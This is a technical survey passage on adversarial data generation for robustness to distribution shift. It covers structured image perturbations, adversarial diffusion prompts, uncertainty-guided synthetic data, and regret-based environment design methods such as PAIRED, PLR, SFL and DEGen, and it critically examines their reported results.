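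The penalty γ had surprisingly little influence. Varying it from one millionth to ten thousand left accuracy on SVHN after four rounds between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. In theory γ determines how large a shift the learner prepares for, but the number of rounds seems to have mattered more, perhaps because the fixed number of ascent steps also limits how far an image can move.

In the second test, models labelled every pixel in computer-generated street scenes from SYNTHIA as road, car, building and so on. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Each model was trained on 900 images of one place in one condition and tested on two other places in five conditions. A model trained on a highway at night averaged 13.1% over these ten tests with ERM and 21.8% with one round of altered images. Ordinary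 training at night fits the model to dark scenes, and the altered images partly corrected this. But for a model trained on a New York-like city in spring, the average fell from 20.2% to 17.9%.

### Sharing one perturbation across a domain

The method was less reliable on photographs in later work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, reran it on NICO, a set of object photographs taken in varied contexts. The method scored 66.6% and ERM scored 73.2%, but they used 5 ascent steps per image instead of 15.

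Giving each image its own perturbation may be a poor way to prepare a learner for a change of domain. Such a change, as from grass to snow or from photograph to sketch, affects many images in the same way and often has a repetitive texture. A perturbation fitted to one image lacks this structure. It alters whatever raises the loss on that image, which can be the outline of the animal as easily as the grass behind it. A small perturbation leaves the animal recognisable, but one large enough to resemble a real shift can destroy the features that the learner ought to use. On NICO, accuracy fell sharply as per-image perturbations grew, but held up when all the images in a training domain shared one perturbation.

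Wang and colleagues developed two structured versions for training data that come from several known domains. The first, MAT, learns k perturbations for each domain, mixes them with learned weights and adds the mixture to every image in that domain:

$$\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \delta_i, \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon, \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

A weighted average of perturbations of length at most ε also has length at most ε, so the adversary can reach the same mixtures with k = 1 as with k = 20. Changing k affects only how the search proceeds. The adversary is restricted instead by having to use the same δ for all the images.

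LDAT also restricts the pattern by writing each colour channel of the perturbation as a product AB of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and an inner dimension of 10, the adversary controls 4,480 numbers per channel instead of 50,176. It can produce stripes, gradients and repeated textures, but has too few numbers to draw a detailed outline.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label in training but is misleading at test time. The other sets contain photographs and drawings.

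| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.7 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 28.1 |
| Per-image perturbations | 82.6 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 29.1 |
| MAT | 82.3 | 64.5 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| LDAT | 82.6 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 52.5 |

MAT beats ERM by an average of 8.3 points over the five datasets, but by only about 1 point without Colored MNIST. On that dataset, Wang and colleagues chose hyperparameters using data from the test distribution, which isn't possible when the shift is unknown. They also searched ascent steps between 0.01 and 10 for MAT but fixed the step at 0.1 for per-image perturbations, so MAT's large lead over that method may partly reflect the extra tuning. The result does fit their argument, since a false colour cue is about as uniform across a domain as a shortcut can be. On the natural images, structuring the perturbations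 helps only slightly and inconsistently.

Their theorem adds little support because it only gives a lower bound on how much a linear model relies on a spurious feature. Under certain conditions, this bound stops rising as the spurious correlation gets stronger. A smaller lower bound means the model could rely less on the feature, not that it does.

### Picking transformations from a menu

Another way to keep the adversary's changes plausible is to choose them from a list. In *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019), the adversary is a policy that picks standard image operations, such as rotation, shearing and contrast changes. The learner trains on the transformed images, and the policy learns by policy gradient, with the learner's training loss as its reward.

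Suppose the policy gives equal probability to a rotation, a contrast change and a shear, and the learner's losses on the transformed images are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. Subtracting the mean of 0.7 leaves rewards of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. With a softmax policy and a step size of 3, averaging the update over the three choices changes their probabilities to 23.6%, 28.8% and 47.5%. The learner then trains on more sheared images, and as its loss on them falls, the policy shifts to other transformations.

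Limits on each operation's strength keep the labels correct, and the right limits depend on the task. An image of a duck keeps its label when rotated by 20 degrees, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. The reward doesn't depend on whether the label is still correct, so the designer has to exclude operations that change it in advance. The paper's main tests used the standard CIFAR and ImageNet test sets, which measure ordinary accuracy, not whether the policy prepares a learner for distribution shift.

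A menu also limits what the adversary can show. No combination of rotation and contrast will put a duck in a wood.

### Searching for prompts that raise the loss

A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image, such as a duck in a wood, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, following a written prompt. In *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) choose the prompt adversarially. Gradient ascent can't be applied directly to words, which are discrete, but the diffusion model receives words as vectors. The method therefore adds a few placeholder words to the prompt and adjusts their vectors by gradient ascent on the loss.

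One update on the bird data works as follows:

1. The method takes a training photograph and a mask that marks the bird.
2. The diffusion model paints a new background from the current prompt and leaves the bird's pixels alone.
3. The classifier's loss on the finished image becomes the adversary's reward.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and the denoising steps to the placeholder vectors, which move in the direction that raises the loss.

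After about a thousand updates, the prompts stay fixed. The diffusion model uses them to generate images, and the classifier trains on the original data plus these images. The search takes a lot of compute because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step, so it uses 5 steps per image. The final generation for the bird data uses 15.

These adversarial prompts look for any style or scene on which the classifier fails, and many such scenes will never occur in use. Yeo and colleagues therefore add guidance towards a target. They use CLIP, a model that maps text and images to vectors in a shared space, to compare the generated images with the expected data:

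$$\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(\theta; \tilde{x}, y) - \lambda_t \lVert E_t(c_w) - e_t\rVert^2 + \lambda_i \cos\big(E_i(\tilde{x}),\, e_i\big)\Big]$$

Here w stands for the placeholder vectors, c_w is the prompt they form and x̃ is the generated image. E_t and E_i are CLIP's text and image encoders, and e_t and e_i are the average encodings of the target descriptions and target images. Either kind of guidance can work alone. Text guidance needs a description such as "fog", and image guidance needs about a hundred unlabelled images from the target.

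The guided version requires knowing what the new data will look like, unlike the methods above, such as that of Volpi and colleagues, which prepare a model for an unknown shift.

### Results on birds and camera traps

The bird experiment used a harder version of Waterbirds than the group DRO studies did, with no mismatched backgrounds in its 1,139 training photographs. Yeo and colleagues added up to 839 generated images and tested on a balanced set of all four combinations of bird type and background. They used the prompt "nature" for unguided, non-adversarial generation.

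Unguided adversarial prompts did no better than "nature" when few images were added, and worse when many were. They produced strange scenes that fooled the classifier but looked nothing like the test photographs. Prompts from an earlier method, ALIA, worked better. ALIA captions sample images from the target and has a language model summarise the captions as descriptions such as "standing on the beach looking up", without using the classifier. Adversarial prompts guided towards these descriptions gave the best results when few images were added.

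The generated images show why. ALIA uses the same scenes for both kinds of bird, so many of its images repeat combinations that the classifier already handles. The guided adversary learns separate prompts for each class, and guidance keeps its images to natural scenes. Among these, the classifier fails mainly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the adversary mostly generates the two missing groups. Nobody has to name the shortcut, but the descriptions must include both land and water.

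Accuracy on the balanced set was 84.0% with text guidance, 77.3% with image guidance, and 72.7% with image guidance that used a different distance measure. A practitioner without labelled target data would have trouble choosing among these options.

The second dataset, iWildCam, has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The training set had about 6,000 images in seven classes, and the test images came from two new locations. Yeo and colleagues guided the adversary with 256 unlabelled photographs, 64 from each test location by day and 64 by night. They added 2,224 generated images, the same number as in the earlier work on ALIA. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

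| Source of generated images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the class name only | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Guided adversary trained against the ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| Guided adversary trained against the ViT | 83.9 | 77.2 |

The ViT gains 4 points from images generated against it and nothing from those generated against the ResNet, which fits Yeo and colleagues' conclusion that each model learns best from images generated against it. For the ResNet, the choice between the two sets of images makes a difference of only 0.1 points, so its gain of 11 points doesn't depend on finding that particular network's weaknesses. Much of the gain may come from the guidance towards the two locations.

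On this dataset, adversarial prompts were also useful without guidance, beating ALIA with only 556 generated images. Cutting the number of images from 2,224 to 556 lowered the adversarial methods' scores by 1 to 3 points and ALIA's by 9. These results compare whole procedures rather than just the generated images, because ALIA did best when the classifier trained on all the data from the start, while the adversarial images worked best when Yeo and colleagues retrained only the final layer of an existing classifier.

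### Results on corrupted images

The third task was to estimate the distance to each point in an indoor photograph. The diffusion model received the true depth map along with the prompt and generated a new room that matched the map. For each type of prompt, Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 80,000 generated images. The tests used held-out photographs with fog, blur, noise and other corruptions added, or rooms from another dataset, Replica. The table gives each network's average error, multiplied by 100.

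| Extra training data | Clean | Common corruptions | 3D corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random prompt vectors | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Adversarial prompts, starting from the original image | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |
| Style augmentation | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 |

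The adversary clearly helps on common corruptions. The best adversarial version cuts the error by 15%, while the other generated images don't reduce it at all. On 3D corruptions, which account for scene geometry, most of the benefit comes from having varied images, since even random prompt vectors produce most of the improvement. These gains come with a 10% higher error on clean photographs.

Style augmentation, shown in the last row, repaints training images in other visual styles and uses neither a diffusion model nor an adversary. It beats the best adversarial version everywhere except on Replica, which makes the case for an adversary much weaker. With a second depth model, its error on common corruptions was 2.80, compared with 3.35 for the best adversarial prompts and 3.76 without extra data (this model has a different error scale). Finding one adversarial prompt took about half an hour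 on an A100 graphics processor, and the first model needed 32 prompts, so style augmentation, which needs less compute, is the natural method to try first.

Guidance helped when the diffusion model could generate the corruption. For blur, ten guided images were enough to improve substantially on the unguided adversary. Guidance didn't work for image noise, because the word "noise" is ambiguous and the sample images shared features other than noise.

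Yeo and colleagues also compared eight rounds of searching, generating and fine-tuning with one round that used the same total number of prompts and images. Both reached about the same error, so in this case finding a varied set of failures once was enough.

### When the generator changes what the image shows

The methods above keep the recorded label and change the image, so the adversary can get a high reward by making the label wrong. This is worse than a mislabelled photograph in an ordinary dataset, because the adversary searches for such errors and can repeat one in thousands of images.

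An image can end up with more than one correct label even when the labelled object is kept intact. On iWildCam, the method preserved the animal's pixels, but the generator sometimes painted a second animal elsewhere, such as an elephant beside a giraffe. Guidance made this more likely because the sample images from the target locations also contained animals.

Yeo and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding the adversary for lowering the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and equal probabilities for all seven classes, rather than for raising the cross-entropy for the recorded label. The table compares the two rewards for three predictions on an image labelled "giraffe". In the first and third rows, the remaining 5% is split evenly over the other classes.

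| Prediction | Loss for "giraffe" (adversary raises it) | Distance from equal probabilities (adversary lowers it) |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffe, 95% | 0.05 | 4.11 |
| Equal for all classes | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Elephant, 95% | 4.79 | 4.11 |

The original reward is highest when the generator paints a clear elephant, whereas the new one favours images that leave the classifier unsure. A clear elephant now scores no higher than an image the classifier confidently gets right. With the new reward, the generator tended to camouflage the animal against its surroundings, but the reward still allows it to add an animal that isn't among the seven classes.

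In the depth task, longer searches produced images of rooms that no longer matched the depth map. Yeo and colleagues stopped the search when the first model's error reached 0.08, about 3.4 times its error on clean photographs. They also tried starting the generation from a partly noised copy of the original photograph, which keeps the result closer to the original. This variant gave the lower errors in the table above, so restricting the adversary improved the learner. In the task of labelling every pixel in a scene, the available generator's images matched its instructions too loosely to be useful training data.

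ALIA filters its generated images using a trained classifier's confidence, but this would work poorly for adversarial images, which are designed to make the classifier fail. The filter would remove useful images along with those that no longer match their labels, just as discarding high-loss examples does in a fixed dataset. The check therefore needs a model other than the one being trained. One option is to score how well each image fits its category, using embeddings of the category's name and of real examples, and to apply the score both during and after generation. The search then favours images that the classifier is likely to get wrong but that are still typical enough to deserve their label. This constraint depends on the quality of the embedding model. If that model also treats water as evidence of a waterbird, it will give a waterbird in a wood a low score.

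A less aggressive approach is to generate images of a chosen difficulty instead of seeking the highest loss. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data*, give the generator a measure of learning difficulty as an extra input. They got the best performance by adding only 10% synthetic data, and on ImageNet they saved 63.4 hours of processor time compared with the previous best method.

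### Generating images that leave the learner unsure

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) also rewards uncertainty, but for a learner that trains only on generated images. The method, Deliberate Practice, starts with images generated from class names. The learner trains on these until its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving. The diffusion model then generates new images on which the learner's predictions are uncertain, these join the training set, and the cycle repeats.

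The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the learner's prediction f:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{c} f(c \mid x)\,\log f(c \mid x)$$

At each denoising step, the method estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the learner's entropy on it, and adjusts the image to raise that entropy. A coefficient ω sets the size of the adjustment. At ω = 0, the diffusion model generates ordinary images of the class.

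Entropy does not depend on the label, so the generator is not rewarded for clearly drawing the wrong class, but it is not rewarded for images that the classifier confidently gets wrong either. With two classes, a prediction of 50% each has an entropy of 0.69. If the classifier gives "landbird" 95% for an image of a duck in a wood, the entropy is only 0.20, the same as for a correct prediction made with equal confidence. Deliberate Practice therefore does little to favour the examples that expose a strong shortcut, which a loss-maximising adversary would find first.

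Too much uncertainty is also harmful. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a learner on 130,000 ordinary generated images, then added 130,000 with higher entropy. Accuracy rose with ω up to a point and then fell, probably because many of the most uncertain images show nothing recognisable. They saw the same pattern when they generated up to 2.4 million images and kept the 130,000 with the highest entropy. Guidance makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate, but it needed about a fifth of the compute that filtering did overall because no images are discarded.

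They also found reason to keep updating the search instead of choosing a fixed set of hard images at the start. Earlier in training, the learner had often made fewer errors on the images that it misclassified when they were added, so an image's difficulty depends on the learner's current state. For the class "school bus", the early batches had odd colours, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

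With the same number of training steps, Deliberate Practice needed much less data than generating all the images in advance. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it used 400,000 images to match the accuracy that the fixed approach reached with 3 million. On the full 1,000 classes, it was more accurate with 640,000 images than the fixed approach was with 13 million. The models were trained on generated images and tested on real photographs, so this is a controlled result about one kind of distribution shift.

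Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tested other shifts, using four variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A has photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 1,000-class models.

| Training data | Original validation set | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
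|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real photographs | 82.6 | 70.9 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| 64 million generated images, fixed set | 54.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
| 9.1 million images, Deliberate Practice | 55.1 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

Deliberate Practice beats training on real photographs by 3.5 points on drawings and 12.6 on renditions, but does far worse on both sets of photographs. Training on the fixed set of generated images already beats training on real photographs by 7.9 points on renditions, so most of the advantage there doesn't come from choosing uncertain images. The diffusion model learned from a huge collection of pictures that includes art and cartoons, and the generated images probably pass some of that variety on to the learner.

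The last two rows give a better idea of what the guidance adds, which is 3 to 5 points on each of the four variants with a seventh of the images. But the two results come from different research groups with different training set-ups, so the guidance may not account for the whole difference. The experiments that hold the set-up constant report accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

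## Setting the reward for generated environments

An adversary that generates images can get a high reward by making the label wrong, but one that generates mazes can't, because the simulator determines whether the learner has reached the goal. The main danger with mazes is that the adversary builds an impossible one, and whether this gets a high reward depends on how the adversary's reward is defined.

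The learner here is a reinforcement-learning agent that moves through simulated environments and maximises its return, the total reward from one attempt. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as one arrangement of walls.

### How an adversary builds a maze

In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the maze is a grid with 169 free cells. The adversary is a neural network that places one object at a time: first the learner's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall. The learner sees only a small area around itself, and it earns nothing unless it reaches the goal:

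$$\text{return} = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{steps allowed}}$$

The simplest reward for the adversary is the negative of the learner's return, which applies Wald's rule to level design. The adversary can then maximise its reward by walling off the goal. Every attempt gives the learner a return of zero, so the policy-gradient update has no better attempts to reinforce. The learner stops improving, and the adversary's reward gives it no incentive to generate different levels.

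Limiting the adversary's power helps only while the limit is in place. In a second experiment, the learner controlled a simulated one-legged hopper while the adversary pushed on its joints. Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's strength gradually over 300 rounds of training. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, it drove the learner's reward to zero for the rest of the run.

### PAIRED and the regret reward

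Regret, the best achievable return minus the learner's, is zero on a sealed maze and close to zero on one that the learner has mastered. Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED) estimates regret with a second agent. The learner is called the protagonist, and the second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same levels. One round works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level.
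2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The training code estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return:

$$\widehat{\text{regret}} = \max_{j} R^{A}_{j} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R^{P}_{j}$$

4. The adversary and the antagonist update to raise the regret, and the protagonist updates to lower it.

The antagonist's return doesn't depend on what the protagonist does, so the protagonist lowers the regret simply by raising its own return.

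This reward also favours the easiest level that the protagonist fails, because the return is higher for shorter routes. Suppose each attempt can last up to 250 steps, and the protagonist fails two mazes that the antagonist solves in 50 and 200 steps. The antagonist's returns are 0.82 and 0.28, so the adversary's reward is about three times as large for the shorter maze. Once the protagonist learns to solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones to keep getting a reward.

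### What the theorem assumes

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret over all levels under two conditions. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the adversary and antagonist must be playing the best joint response to the protagonist. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum, and then applies the minimax theorem.

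Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This guarantee means little if the antagonist performs poorly, which can happen even at equilibrium. Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium.

A second theorem shows that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, minimax regret selects a policy that does so too, provided that returns vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. For example, suppose one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while five others each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each policy. Training on random levels favours the policies that sometimes fail, because they average 80 rather than 75. But their worst-case regret is 100, compared with 25 for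 the policy that always earns 75, so minimax regret selects that policy.

The maze reward doesn't meet this last condition. Successful attempts earn between 0.1 and nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is 0.1. A policy that gives up on long mazes, where the best possible return is 0.3, can therefore have lower worst-case regret than one that solves every maze but sometimes loses 0.4 by taking a detour. The success guarantee doesn't cover the experiments in the same paper, although a maze reward that depended less on speed would meet the condition.

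### Transfer to mazes designed by people

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on levels that the adversary had not built. All three methods did well on open grids with few blocks, but minimax training was clearly worse than the other two on grids with 50 blocks. The table gives the success rate on the two hardest human-designed levels, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

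| Test level | Random levels | Minimax adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

PAIRED's 18% is nine successes in 50 attempts, so one good run could account for most of it. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) trained agents on similar mazes with a newer implementation. Agents trained on random levels solved 51% of attempts on a labyrinth and 99% on a standard maze, and those trained with PAIRED did about as well overall. The zeros that Dennis and colleagues reported for random levels in 2020 are therefore probably due to how they trained that baseline as well as to the levels themselves.

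The way the adversary places objects also mattered. In an alternative design, it went through the grid cell by cell and could fill any number of cells. Agents trained this way learned to solve only mazes with a shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes, on which the regret is always zero, so it never receives a signal to improve.

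### Three rewards on four levels

The table compares the choices of reward on four levels, which the learner solves with probability 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A perfect agent would always solve the first three, and the fourth is unsolvable. For simplicity, the return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The table also includes PAIRED's estimate for an antagonist that is no better than the learner and makes four attempts.

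| Solve rate p | Low return, 1 − p | True regret | Estimate with weak antagonist | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0 (unsolvable) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Low return selects the unsolvable level. True regret selects the level with a solve rate of 0.1, where the learner has the most room to improve. Learnability selects the level with a solve rate of 0.5, where the learner has plenty of both successes and failures to compare.

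True regret is hard to compute because it requires the best policy for every new level, and finding that policy is usually as hard as the original problem. PAIRED's substitute depends on the antagonist's skill. With the weak antagonist in the table, the probability of at least one success in four attempts is 0.94 on the second level and 0.34 on the third. Subtracting the learner's solve rate gives 0.44 and 0.24, so the estimate ranks the two levels in the opposite order from true regret.

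The regret estimate fails completely on a level that needs a skill neither agent has. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes. If neither the antagonist nor the learner has ever used a key, both fail whenever the door blocks the way, so the estimated regret is zero, as it would be on an unsolvable level. The adversary is then rewarded little for building such levels, and neither agent learns to use the key. PAIRED performed extremely poorly on test levels that required the key.

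A stronger antagonist can cause a different problem. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing simulator, PAIRED's adversary exploited whatever the antagonist did better than the protagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones.

### Replaying high-scoring random levels

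Jiang and colleagues search through random levels instead of training an adversary network. Their version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) alternates between two kinds of episode. In the first, the learner attempts a new random level without training on it, and the level enters a buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the second, the learner trains on a level drawn from the buffer, where levels with higher estimated regret are more likely to be chosen.

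Earlier versions of PLR also trained on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, this can raise the worst-case regret above its minimum by up to 2B(1 − p), where B is the range of possible returns and p is the share of episodes that replay a level. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the episodes are replays, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels removes this term, but the guarantee still holds only if regret is known exactly.

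In practice, PLR uses scores based on the learner's value function V(s), its own prediction of the return from state s. Two scores are common:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(0, \hat{A}_t), \qquad \text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

Positive value loss (PVL) averages the advantage Â_t, the outcome minus the prediction at step t, and counts negative values as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the best possible return with R_max, the highest return the learner has achieved on that level so far.

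Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes and on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The circuits were outside the training range, because the track generator used at most 12 control points and couldn't reproduce them. PLR beat PAIRED and training on random levels in both environments. On the circuits, the agent did significantly better when it didn't train on new random levels, although it then trained on only half as much data. Combining replay with PAIRED's adversary improved on PAIRED but still did worse than training on random tracks.

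### Common regret estimates follow success

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether these scores pick out useful levels. They took the best learner that PLR had trained with MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates using laser distance readings. They scored 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of solve rate. MaxMC rose slightly with the solve rate and did not correlate with p(1 − p). PVL correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it was so noisy that levels the learner had already mastered often scored as high as those it was still learning.

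For solvable levels with a pass-or-fail outcome, regret is about 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a score that rises with success is a poor estimate of regret. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes this mismatch, because a robot that sees only its surroundings can't predict its return well. For example, in the extreme case where the learner predicts 0.5 on every level, MaxMC gives 0.5 to a level it has mastered and −0.5 to one it has never solved.

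Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures the solve rate, p, directly. By default, the learner first attempts 5,000 random levels without training on them. SFL keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), trains the learner for 50 rounds on a mixture of these and new random levels, and then repeats the search. In this product, p reflects how often the learner gets a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p reflects how much it could still improve. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome.

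This is no longer a worst-case reward. A level that the learner solves 1% of the time scores 0.01, barely more than an unsolvable one, and the minimax-regret guarantee doesn't apply. Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable random levels, found the ones on which each learner did worst, and retested it on those. Even without the guarantee, SFL did best on these levels in both JaxNav and the maze environment Minigrid. But all the methods performed about equally over the full set of single-robot JaxNav levels, and most of them did on Minigrid's hand-designed mazes.

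Much of the evidence for SFL therefore comes from rare levels within the range of the training generator. SFL also beat the other methods in a test that went beyond that range. The learners trained with four robots at a time and were tested on hand-designed levels with one, two, four or ten.

Rutherford and colleagues also trained a learner with the score 1 − p, using only levels known to be solvable. On such levels the score is close to true regret, and in JaxNav with one robot the learner matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. The same score performed poorly when the pool included unsolvable levels. The regret objective itself may therefore be sound, with the weakness in how it is estimated.

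### A score for wasted opportunities

Mead and colleagues propose a different estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). PVL rewards levels on which the learner does better than it predicted, but hard levels usually produce the opposite. MNA looks for attempts in which the learner reached a promising position and then lost it. Over n steps from time t, with rewards r and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight, the estimate is

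$$\hat{G}^{(n)}_t = \max_{0 \le k \le n} Z_k - Z_n, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

Z_k is the return the learner would predict after k steps, including any reward it has already collected. Suppose there are no intermediate rewards, no discounting, and the predictions are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. The learner could have had 0.7 but ended with 0.2, so the two-step estimate is the difference, 0.5. If the predictions rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the estimate is zero. The full score averages these estimates over different values of n and over the whole attempt.

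The highest prediction is a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve if the value function is exact and the environment is deterministic. A learned value function can be too optimistic, which would give an unsolvable level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero if the learner has never solved the level. This rule removes some useful levels, since a learner with a solve rate of 0.1 has a 66% chance of failing four attempts in a row. A level that needs an entirely new skill scores zero until the learner solves it by chance, which is the same limitation as with an antagonist that can't use the key.

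### Rewarding the generator as it builds

An adversary that builds a whole maze in advance gets one reward for dozens of decisions and can't easily tell which wall mattered. Mead and colleagues' generator, DEGen, builds the level while the learner explores it. Whenever unbuilt cells come into the learner's view, the generator fills them in before the learner moves again. Its reward for each decision is the part of the regret score that builds up before its next decision:

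$$r_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=t_j}^{t_{j+1}-1} \hat{G}_t$$

Here t_j is the learner's step at the generator's jth decision, and T is the length of the attempt. The generator also makes no decisions about areas the learner never sees. Such decisions would only add noise to its reward.

The table gives mean solve rates in per cent over eight training runs. All the tests used hand-designed levels: eight ordinary mazes, eight mazes that require a key, and 20 levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The sizes refer to the training levels. ACCEL is a version of PLR that also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels.

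| Method | Maze, 13 × 13 | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76 | 52 | – | – | 0 |
| SFL | 88 | 68 | – | – | 2 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83 | 29 | – | – | 36 |
| PLR with MNA | 92 | 84 | 77 | 43 | 36 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86 | 72 | – | – | 51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91 | 90 | 57 | 31 | 21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 96 | 93 | 78 | 80 | 49 |

Changing only the score from MaxMC to MNA raised PLR's result on the key mazes from 29% to 84%, which is the clearest evidence for MNA. In Sokoban, the same change made no difference to PLR and cut ACCEL's solve rate by more than half. Mead and colleagues suggest that most solvable random Sokoban levels are already hard, so a score that favours hard levels adds little. Four of the 20 Sokoban levels were not solved by any method.

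DEGen has a large advantage only on the biggest mazes, 21 × 21, where it leads by 37 points and random search rarely finds a maze that needs the key. At 17 × 17 it beats PLR by one point, although Mead and colleagues write that it substantially outperforms the replay methods on both larger sizes. A generator that used MNA but built each maze in advance scored only 34% on ordinary mazes, far below the score from training on random levels, so DEGen's denser reward and more varied levels seem to matter a great deal. DEGen takes about 26 hours to train on one graphics processor, against 7 for PLR, and Mead and colleagues gave each method the same number of learner updates rather than the same computing time.

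### Language models that write levels and policies

A language model can write a level as a program, which allows changes that a grid of cells can't express. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use GPT-5.2 to write both the levels and the policies that attempt them, all in Python. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several variations of the current policy, and the system keeps the one that does best on the newest level.
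2. The system tests every policy so far on every level so far.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the highest success rate on its worst level. The agent draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each episode.
4. The model writes several variations of the newest level, and the system keeps the one on which the mixture does worst.

The mixture protects against forgetting. Suppose one policy solves level A 100% of the time and level B 20% of the time, while another solves level A 40% of the time and level B 90% of the time. Using the first policy in 38% of episodes and the second in the rest gives a success rate of about 63% on both levels, whereas neither policy alone exceeds 40% on its harder level.

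Step 4 rewards low return, the same objective that led Dennis and colleagues' adversary to seal off the goal. It works here because the level-writing code must use fixed checks for solvability. In the mazes, a search checks for a route to the goal, including access to the keys, and the system rejects levels that fail. This works only where someone can write such a check.

Sygkounas and colleagues tested the policies on three standard Minigrid levels and on Town02, a map in the driving simulator CARLA that COvolve had not used in training. The mixture and the latest single policy both succeeded every time on the Minigrid levels. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because these levels were much simpler than the ones the system had evolved and the policies contained a path-planning algorithm. On Town02, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time and the latest policy 62%, but with only two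 training runs and standard deviations of 5 and 9 points, the difference could be chance. Both policies came from the same adversarial process, so these tests measure the effect of mixing policies but not of choosing levels adversarially.

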